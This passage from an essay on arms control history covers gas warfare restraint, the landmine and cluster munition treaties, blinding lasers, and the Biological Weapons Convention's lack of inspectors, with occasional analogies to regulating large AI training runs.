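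Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from the late 1930s. China had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt warned that the United States would treat further gas attacks on China as attacks on itself and would retaliate in kind. Japanese forces still used gas in China at times, and the United States did not carry out the threat. But Japan almost never used gas against American troops. Japan seems to have found a promise to retaliate on another country's behalf less convincing than the victim's own ability to retaliate.

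### Why the armies in Europe held back

Many people expected gas to be used in the next European war, and Britain issued masks to most of its population. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey on Allied policy, describes chemical weapons as a constant background concern in Western strategy. The Allies meant to use them only if the enemy did so first, and kept stocks close to the fighting so they could retaliate. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship loaded with mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The leaking agent injured hundreds of people, but the incident did not lead to gas warfare.

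This restraint extended only to the battlefield. The German state murdered enormous numbers of Jews and other prisoners with gas in extermination camps. Those victims could not retaliate, and the Protocol covered only war between its parties.

Price and Tannenwald report a near-consensus among historians that gas stayed off the battlefield because the two sides threatened each other with retaliation, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Scholars disagree about how much each of these mattered.

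There is direct evidence for deterrence. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to calculate coldly whether using gas would benefit Britain. He dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate against British cities and partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, also finds that fear of Allied retaliation influenced the German armed forces.

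But fear of retaliation should also have protected cities from ordinary bombs. Britain and Germany could each answer an air raid with another, yet they bombed each other's cities for years. Price and Tannenwald ask why this fear should have prevented gas attacks when it didn't prevent incendiary bombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships.

In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares the wartime limits on gas with those on bombing civilians and sinking merchant ships. His explanation is military culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about how to win. Britain's air force had built itself around bombing and Germany's submarine arm around attacking shipping, but no major army had built its plans around gas. Germany entered the war before it had turned many of its newest agents into usable weapons. Quick victories with ordinary weapons then made gas seem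 less necessary, and a growing shortage of raw materials made it harder to produce.

Richard Price, another political scientist, attributes the restraint to a taboo, a prohibition so strong that people rule out the act instead of weighing its benefits. He and Nina Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared for gas warfare because law and public disgust had stopped gas from becoming an ordinary weapon. They think fear of retaliation also depended on the taboo, since governments already saw using gas as crossing an important line.

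In their account, this special status owed much to chance. After 1918, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and budgets, and the frightened public came to favor a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through an absolute prohibition, although a subcommittee of experts had advised treating gas like other weapons. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Protocol.

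Legro's and Price's accounts are partly compatible, because stigma is one reason an army might neglect a weapon. Price's claim is harder to check, because it depends on what armies would have done if nobody had condemned gas. Churchill's request shows that at least one wartime leader was prepared to consider gas on its military merits, and his chiefs' lack of enthusiasm fits Legro's account better than it fits a taboo.

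### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq broke the Protocol more openly than any state since Italy. During its 1980–1988 war with Iran, it used mustard gas and nerve agents, which stop the body from controlling its muscles and breathing. The attacks killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians. Both countries were parties to the Protocol. Iran began a chemical weapons programme during the war but never retaliated with them on a comparable scale.

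In March 1984, specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General examined patients and samples in Iran and confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq. After further UN missions, the Council named Iraq in March 1986 but imposed no sanctions. Several of its leading members were more worried about an Iranian victory. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq, and killed several thousand civilians. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* notes that the Protocol implicitly excludes internal conflicts, so it is doubtful that it covered such attacks.

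Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, when it said that it supported the general rule against gas but had a right to defend its territory. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told European critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that the denials helped confirm that using gas was abnormal. That may be true, but the denials did not protect the Iranians and Kurds under attack.

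The investigations led governments to establish a standing procedure in 1987, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. Zanders credits the Protocol with providing the legal foundation for it. A conference in Paris reaffirmed the ban in January 1989, but by then the war was over and Iraq had faced almost no consequences for using gas.

### Victims who could not answer

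The three explanations have different implications for victims who have no gas of their own. If fear of retaliation restrains governments, they should use gas against such victims whenever it would help. If military culture determines whether gas is used, the victim's arsenal should matter much less than the attacker's own plans and stocks. A taboo should protect these victims too, but Price and Tannenwald argue that it developed among states that called themselves civilised and was weaker in wars against people those states did not consider civilised.

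| Attacker and victim | Could the victim answer in kind? | Did the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against France and Britain, 1915 | Only after some months | Yes |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No, though the United States threatened to | Yes |
| Germany and Britain against each other, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Only to a small extent | No |
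| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Only to a small extent | Yes |

In every case of use in the table, the victim could not retaliate at once or on the same scale. It is more telling that Italy did not use gas against the British and Americans in the Second World War, and that Iraq did not use it against the American-led coalition in 1991. Italy, Japan and Iraq all had gas and troops trained to use it, so a lack of readiness does not explain why these same attackers spared enemies who could retaliate.

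Price and Tannenwald's exception for people seen as uncivilised would also fit much of this pattern. Some Europeans thought Ethiopians uncivilised, but Ethiopians also had no gas, so we cannot tell from these cases whether contempt or the lack of a deterrent led to the use of gas.

The American war against Japan is a better test. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, and that the United States had no retaliation to fear, though Japan could still have retaliated against China, so there was a small risk. The Protocol bound neither country, because neither had ratified it. Wartime racism against the Japanese was intense, so a taboo that protected only people Americans saw as civilised equals should have been weak. Roosevelt nevertheless promised in 1943 that the United States would not use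 gas first. After his death, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of using it against Japanese holdouts, but the government did not adopt the idea before the war ended. Some of the restraint may therefore have depended on Roosevelt's own convictions.

Price and Tannenwald also list the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as cases where armies refrained from using gas although they did not fear retaliation in kind. Several of these are weaker evidence than the Pacific case. The Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam. American forces used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam, though their government said the Protocol did not cover it. The United States accused Soviet forces of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan, a charge that remains disputed. Even so, many armies that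 could have gassed a weaker enemy did not, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain why there were so few gas attacks, though it explains much about who suffered them.

### Secret development

A country can retaliate against a gas attack because the attack is obvious at once, but it cannot respond to a new gas that an enemy is developing in secret. For most of the twentieth century, such development also broke no rule, since the Protocol covered only use. In Zanders's account, the League's military advisers thought in 1920 that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question and that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war. In 1921 the British politician Robert Cecil proposed that scientists publish all their research on war gases, because he thought shared knowledge would remove the advantage of using them, but governments kept working in secret.

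Germany developed nerve agents in secret. Its chemists discovered tabun in 1936 and the more lethal sarin soon afterwards, and a German factory produced thousands of tonnes of tabun during the war. The Allies had no equivalent and did not understand what Germany had until their troops captured the shells in 1945. According to a well-known account, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. If so, Germany held back its nerve agents partly because of a mistaken belief about Allied weapons.

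Even after one state discovers another's secret weapons programme, reciprocity helps little, because responding in kind means developing the same weapon and adds a second programme. The United States and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents during the Cold War, partly to deter the other. A secret AI training run is more like developing a chemical weapon than using one, because it takes place indoors and injures nobody when it begins. A rival that responded with its own dangerous run would add to the danger that the ban was meant to prevent.

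Reciprocity also requires states to keep the weapon they have promised not to use first. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned stockpiles too, so its parties could no longer retaliate in kind and had to rely on inspectors to find hidden supplies.

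## Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers: bans upheld by stigma

Two later treaties, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, forbid their parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, respectively, under any circumstances. Banning stockpiles ruled out retaliation in kind, but neither treaty created an inspectorate to take its place. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters small explosives called submunitions over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and can kill people for years afterwards.

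Both treaties rely mainly on stigma, which enforces a ban when using a weapon would damage a government's reputation so much that the government prefers to do without it. A state that never joined the treaty can suffer this damage too. Its allies may refuse to take part in an operation, legislators may block exports, and banks may stop lending to the manufacturer. The United States had not joined the cluster munitions convention, but in 2016 Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, said it would stop, partly because the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved. The gas taboo is an extreme form of stigma. Under ordinary stigma, governments still weigh a weapon's usefulness against the criticism, and may decide to use it.

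### Reports, deadlines and campaigners

A state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty must report within 180 days how many mines it holds and where its minefields are, and must update the report every year. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its land, though it can ask for more time to clear. The cluster convention allows eight years to destroy stocks. Both treaties let parties keep some weapons for training and research, and both require them to criminalize violations. Article 21 of the cluster convention also obliges parties to discourage other states from using cluster munitions, although it lets them fight alongside allies that use them.

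No international body routinely checks the reports, and neither treaty sets penalties for states. In the Mine Ban Treaty's first 25 years, its parties never sent a fact-finding mission. Campaign groups do most of the monitoring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, publishes the annual *Landmine Monitor*, and its partner, the Cluster Munition Coalition, publishes the *Cluster Munition Monitor*. Their researchers collect official reports, casualty records, and photographs and videos of weapons in use. Both groups advocate for the treaties they assess, which is a reason for caution, but they have published evidence against states that joined the treaties as well as states that haven't.

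Many governments are careless about the reports they owe. According to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest findings on cluster munitions, five parties have never filed a first report and only about half file the annual updates regularly. Missing a deadline also has few consequences. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), produced by the two campaigns' joint organisation, ICBL-CMC, notes that Greece and Ukraine still have mines they should have destroyed by March 2008 and June 2010 respectively.

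### The record

The figures below come from the 2026 editions of the two monitors, as reported in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and by Mines Action Canada (2026). Both organisations belong to the campaigns.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| States that have destroyed all declared stocks | 94 | 42 |
| Weapons destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million submunitions |
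| Use by parties in the latest period | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Use by other states | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other unexploded weapons | 1,063 |
| Withdrawals so far | Five | One |

The parties have mostly refrained from using the banned weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party since governments adopted the convention in 2008. Before Ukraine, the only confirmed case of a party's forces laying new antipersonnel mines was in Yemen in 2011. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, another party, of laying mines on their border, which Cambodia denied.

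Trade and production have also shrunk. According to Handicap International, at least 15 countries once supplied cluster munitions to at least 60 others. It knows of no party to the convention that has supplied them since 2010, except for purposes the convention allows. More than 50 countries used to make antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch now lists 15 outside the mine treaty that make them or keep the option open, up from 12 a year earlier.

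Casualties are a poor measure of compliance because old mines cause them as well as new ones. Recorded mine casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose again. Myanmar and Syria, neither a party to the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) attributes Syria's increase mainly to people returning to mined land after the government fell in 2024. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, also cause casualties. ICBL-CMC found that improvised mines caused about a third of all casualties in 2024.

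Cluster munition casualties depend more directly on current fighting. They rose by nearly 240% in 2025, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), and 927 of the 1,063 victims were in Ukraine, which, like Russia, does not belong to the convention.

### How much credit the treaties deserve

Much of this compliance required no change in behavior. Of the 162 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, 157 report having no stockpiles, but only 94 states have ever finished destroying one. At least 60 parties therefore seem to have had no mines to give up. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which had large stockpiles and expected to need them, never joined. Most parties have also been at peace since they joined, so they had little reason to lay mines.

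Britain is better evidence that a ban can change conduct. Its forces used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. During the final negotiations in Dublin in 2008, the British government wanted an exception for two types it considered acceptable, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown eventually agreed to give up both. Britain finished destroying its stocks in 2013. Precision weapons had made cluster munitions less useful, and some of the stocks were old, but those reasons alone had not persuaded the government to scrap them all.

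The effect of the treaties is harder to separate from that of the campaigns behind them. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty existed, and then used almost none for three decades without joining. Public revulsion and the campaign can therefore explain the start of that policy without the treaty. The treaty may have made the policy harder to abandon, because most American allies had joined and would object. It also gave campaigners a simple standard to apply to everyone, so they no longer had to argue about whether a particular minefield was justified.

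Governments outside the treaties also treat the weapons as shameful, at least when an enemy uses them. UN News (2025) reports that Israel accused Iran of firing cluster munitions at it in June 2025, although neither country belongs to the convention and Israel has made the weapons itself. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, including 25 that were not parties to it. But a government gives up little by accusing an enemy or voting for a resolution. These acts show that governments know cluster munitions are stigmatized, but the stigma did not stop Iran from using them again in 2026.

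### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, before any army had put blinding lasers into general service, governments added a protocol on them to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, and it does not prohibit development, production or stockpiling. Armies may still use lasers that measure distance, disable optical equipment or dazzle people temporarily, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

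At least two countries had shown interest in blinding lasers. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could do the same. The Pentagon announced a policy against blinding lasers in September 1995 and cancelled the army's weapon the next month. China later joined the protocol, and production of its laser reportedly ended around 2000. The timing suggests that the negotiations and the campaign against the weapon stopped at least the American programme.

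Armies gave up little by forgoing the weapon, however. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and goggles can weaken it, and a soldier close enough to use one can often use a rifle instead. The protocol did not ban the more useful military lasers. The 1899 ban on gas shells also came before the weapon, and it failed once gas seemed to offer a way to break the deadlock in the trenches. No war has yet given armies a comparable reason to want blinding lasers, so the protocol's clean record is little evidence of whether they would obey it if they had one.

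One advantage of banning a weapon early is that few factories, military units or careers depend on it yet. A ban on dangerous AI training can no longer have this advantage in full, because some of the world's most valuable companies already depend on large training runs.

### The states that left

Before 2025, the best-known withdrawal from a weapons ban was North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. All five border Russia, and all gave the required six months' notice.

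The five governments said the threat from Russia had grown since they joined the ban. Russia had never accepted it and was using mines extensively in Ukraine, so they argued that their own armies should be free to use them too. Mines are cheap and can slow infantry along a border too long to guard everywhere. Lithuania made a similar argument about cluster munitions, saying that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use.

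Defenders of the treaties dispute the military case for withdrawing and object to the precedent it sets. In Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmines can no longer stop an enemy* (2025), Gary Toombs argues that the humanitarian, environmental and financial costs far outweigh any temporary military advantage. In Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, warned that Lithuania's first withdrawal had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty and might set off a "domino effect". She later noted that Lebanon had joined the treaty during a conflict. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

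Mines can still hold back an enemy. Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's 2023 offensive, though many of the mines were legal anti-vehicle ones. Military analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) thought that leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. The humanitarian argument for a ban is stronger than the claim that mines no longer stop an enemy, because it requires only that the harm to civilians, which may continue for decades, be greater than the military gain.

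The withdrawals are also evidence that the treaty had changed these countries' conduct. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, each destroyed about a million mines, and neither secretly kept a reserve or started production while still a member. Finland now plans to begin making one million mines in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), about two years after leaving the treaty. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, more than a quarter of the number all parties have destroyed since the treaty began, and Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

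Other governments did little to make leaving embarrassing. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged them to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals, but ICBL-CMC described the public reaction as "relatively muted". Stigma depends on criticism from governments whose opinion matters to the violator. In this case those governments sympathised, because many of the remaining parties are NATO allies of the five and share their fear of Russia.

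### Ukraine and the transfers

Ukraine could not lawfully leave in the same way, because under the Mine Ban Treaty a state that gives notice while fighting a war remains a party until the war ends. Ukraine announced its withdrawal in June 2025, and in July it said it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty does not permit suspension, least of all in wartime, and that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new antipersonnel mines, including some delivered by drone.

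Ukraine's justification relies on reciprocity, which the negotiators rejected when they banned mines under all circumstances. A ban that applies whatever the enemy does protects civilians better, but it is hardest on a country whose enemy has not joined. Donors have not punished Ukraine by withdrawing mine-clearance aid. The National reports that Ukraine received 28% of mine-action funding in 2025. Cutting that aid would have hurt civilians more than the army.

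The United States announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, apparently reversing its 1992 halt on mine exports. Congress has restricted exports of cluster munitions every year since 2009, but President Biden used an exception for vital security interests to approve at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). His administration argued that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells, that Russia was already using cluster munitions, and that Ukraine would record where it fired them so it could clear the duds later.

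American policy has since moved further from the bans. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmine use, and that December the United States voted against the UN resolution on cluster munitions for the first time. Russia was the only other country to vote against it. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the monitor's finding that American forces may have scattered mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. The White House has declined to comment.

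In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress that it was ready to let Türkiye send Ukraine rockets, missiles and shells containing more than 10 million submunitions. Türkiye wants to sell old weapons to pay for newer ones, and Ukraine wants more firepower against the Russian invasion. Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US congress records show* notes that Türkiye, which is not a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, had long said it would neither use nor transfer them. It adds that notifying Congress does not mean any have been delivered. Human Rights Watch objects that the weapons are inaccurate and unreliable, and that the duds would harm civilians.

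Handicap International adds that one of the firms that would handle the transfer is Bulgarian, although Bulgaria is a party to the convention. In its letter, the State Department argued, among other things, that Ukraine already had munitions of "the same or essentially similar type", which made the earlier transfers a reason to approve the next one.

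## Biological weapons: a ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but gives no organisation the job of looking for them. Landmine campaigners rely on photographs of weapons, records of the injured and visits to old battlefields, but these methods would not reveal a flask of anthrax bacteria in a locked laboratory. The treaty has 189 parties, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official documents (its depositaries), ran the largest known germ weapons programme while it was a party.

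### A test of purpose

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of germ weapons. Under Article I of the convention, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them (NTI, 1972). The ban covers biological agents and toxins (poisons made by living things), except in types and amounts justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

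The convention has no list of forbidden germs, because doctors and vaccine makers need to work with dangerous organisms, and a list would miss any organism that scientists had not yet created. It allows a laboratory to keep a few grams of anthrax to test a vaccine, but bans a factory from filling bombs with it. In cases between these extremes, compliance depends on what the owner intends to do with the organism.

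Soviet vaccine research shows how little may separate peaceful work from weapons work. According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*, scientists at a Soviet institute gave harmless vaccine strains of anthrax resistance to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same change in a deadly strain would produce a weapon that causes infections doctors could not easily treat.

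### Why the treaty has no inspectors

In the 1960s, diplomats tried to ban chemical and biological weapons together but could not agree on how to inspect the chemical industry. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to make them. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and thought the United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971 and rejected foreign inspectors throughout.

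Western governments doubted that inspectors could find a hidden germ laboratory. They accepted an unverified ban because they thought they were giving up a weapon of little military value. Their reasoning depended on Soviet commanders sharing that view, but Soviet commanders thought germ weapons were useful.

### Consultation and complaint

Article V requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate to solve problems, but it does not require an accused state to open its laboratories. In 1997, Cuba became the first party to call a formal meeting under this article. It accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft over the island. The United States denied it, and the participants could not establish what had happened.

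Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council then starts. The accuser therefore needs evidence before anyone has the right to collect it. The Council's permanent members, which included all three depositaries (the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States), could also veto an investigation. Even if an accused state had to abstain, an ally with a veto could block it.

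An early British draft of the treaty would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged germ attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, and in 1991 they added declarations about past weapons programmes. The declarations are not legally binding, and nobody checks them.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet government signed the convention in April 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people in five main research institutes, three pilot plants, five production plants and many workshops. Soviet planners had hidden wartime weapons capacity inside civilian factories since the 1950s, and Biopreparat extended the practice to weapons research. The defence ministry also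 ran its own germ weapons sites.

Biopreparat's scientists bred bacteria that resisted many antibiotics and worked on the viruses that cause smallpox and Marburg fever. Sergei Popov, who worked at two of its institutes, helped develop microbes meant to make a victim's immune system attack the body. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating.

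### The Sverdlovsk release

The programme's worst known accident happened in April 1979 at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a nearby ceramics factory and the surrounding district. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true number is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

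Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and got the same answer. It did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat explanation was plausible, since anthrax infects livestock and people sometimes catch it by eating infected meat.

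In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it. Meselson then led a team to the city. Two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. The team interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that began at the military site. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The team published its findings in the journal *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*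 later reported genetic evidence from the preserved tissue that was consistent with claims that the site had released a weapon strain known as Anthrax 836.

### The defector and the visits

*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes in detail how Britain and the United States tried to inspect the Soviet programme. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the visits, writes that both governments had collected much worrying intelligence by the mid-1980s but did not confront Moscow. In late 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. This led President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to challenge the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let their experts visit. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

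The first visits took place in January 1991, at four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Negotiations over access had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing clouds of germs. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a technician admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials then contradicted him. In Leningrad, the hosts said milling machines were for grinding salt.

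A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw derelict equipment from the programme Nixon had ended and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve.

In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia said it had stopped offensive research and would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. In practice the visitors gave 24 hours' notice or a little more. They went to four sites in late 1993 and early 1994, but Russia interpreted "site" narrowly. If the visitors wanted to see a neighbouring building that belonged to another organisation, they had to give up one of their other visits.

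Even so, at three of the four sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germ clouds, and space for filling weapons. Russia did not fully account for the programme and never let the visitors into its military biological sites. The process had lapsed by the mid-1990s.

Russian teams, in turn, visited plants owned by the drug company Pfizer in the United States. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly writes that the visits alarmed the American drug industry for years afterwards.

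### What kept the programme hidden

Germs multiply, so a state can keep a small starter culture and grow a large quantity shortly before it needs the weapon. The equipment can fit in an ordinary building. In the late 1990s a Pentagon agency built a small germ plant in Nevada from parts available on the open market, partly to learn whether anyone would notice. Biopreparat was far larger, but its size did not reveal its purpose, because satellite images could not show whether a fermentation tank held a vaccine or a weapon.

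Testing did not expose the Soviet programme either. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but Soviet scientists could test germs in sealed chambers or on animals on a remote island in the Aral Sea. The Sverdlovsk outbreak was the one event that people outside the programme could hardly miss, but it had an innocent explanation that took over a decade to disprove.

Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but they had no proof and no right to inspect, because the states that negotiated the treaty had chosen not to include that right. The visits of 1991–94 suggest that it would have been useful. Inspectors, who knew where to go because of Pasechnik, recognised weapons plants despite the cover stories. AI chips pose a similar difficulty, because the same hardware can run both permitted and forbidden computations.

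### The protocol the United States rejected

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a 218-page compromise. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that about fifty countries, nearly all the participants, supported finishing the talks. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and any further negotiation of such an agreement (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*).

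The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a speech printed as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued that chemical weapons inspectors can visit every important plant because the ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable factories. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of biological facilities that could be relevant, and their number and locations kept changing. The protocol would cover only some of these facilities, and inspectors would visit only some of those covered.

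Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites and declares 500 of them, and that inspectors visit ten of the declared sites each year. If one of the 10,000, picked at random, is a secret weapons laboratory, inspectors have a 0.1% chance of visiting it in any year. If the government deliberately put the laboratory at an undeclared site, the chance would be zero.

Mahley also said that most visits would go to countries unlikely to cheat. The visits could reveal trade secrets, since a competitor can learn about a company's market even from the capacity of its factory, and could expose the weak points of American defences against germ attack. He concluded that no changes to the draft could solve these problems.

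The arithmetic is a good argument against relying on routine visits, but a much weaker one against investigating particular suspected sites. The draft also provided for such investigations, which could have used information from people like Pasechnik. Supporters of the protocol mainly wanted to make a cheating government less confident that it could avoid detection. At a congressional hearing two weeks before the speech, where Mahley also testified, the former ambassador James Leonard said that the protocol was imperfect but would make the United States safer.

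The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that American germ-defence research had come close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomatic sources who said the government had left this work out of its yearly declarations. The treaty allows or bans work according to its purpose, so secrecy makes defensive work hard to tell from a weapons programme.

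The talks might have failed even without the American rejection. Some delegations wanted the protocol to end Western countries' separate export controls on biological equipment, but the United States and its allies refused to end them. The United States then blocked the alternatives too. Less than two hours before the end of a review conference that December, it proposed replacing the negotiating group with annual meetings. The conference ended in disarray, a few weeks after anthrax letters had killed five people in the United States.

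### Russia's complaint and the working group

Russia first used the treaty's complaint procedures in 2022, after invading Ukraine, to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a germ weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both countries denied it. A formal meeting under Article V that September reached no agreement. Russia then made the first Article VI complaint in the treaty's history, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

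Most governments considered the accusation baseless, and the laboratories had done public-health work with open American support. But the treaty had no impartial body that could inspect them and publish a finding. Rissanen had argued twenty years earlier that verification would leave less room for unsupported accusations. Longterm Wiki lists Russia's accusations among the events that led the parties to resume discussing verification.

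In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block its report. CBW Events' report *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

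By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, and the agreed passages count only if they adopt the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode if they failed. If adopted, the draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, but it would not provide for inspectors and would leave verification to a further working group.

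### Cover or restraint

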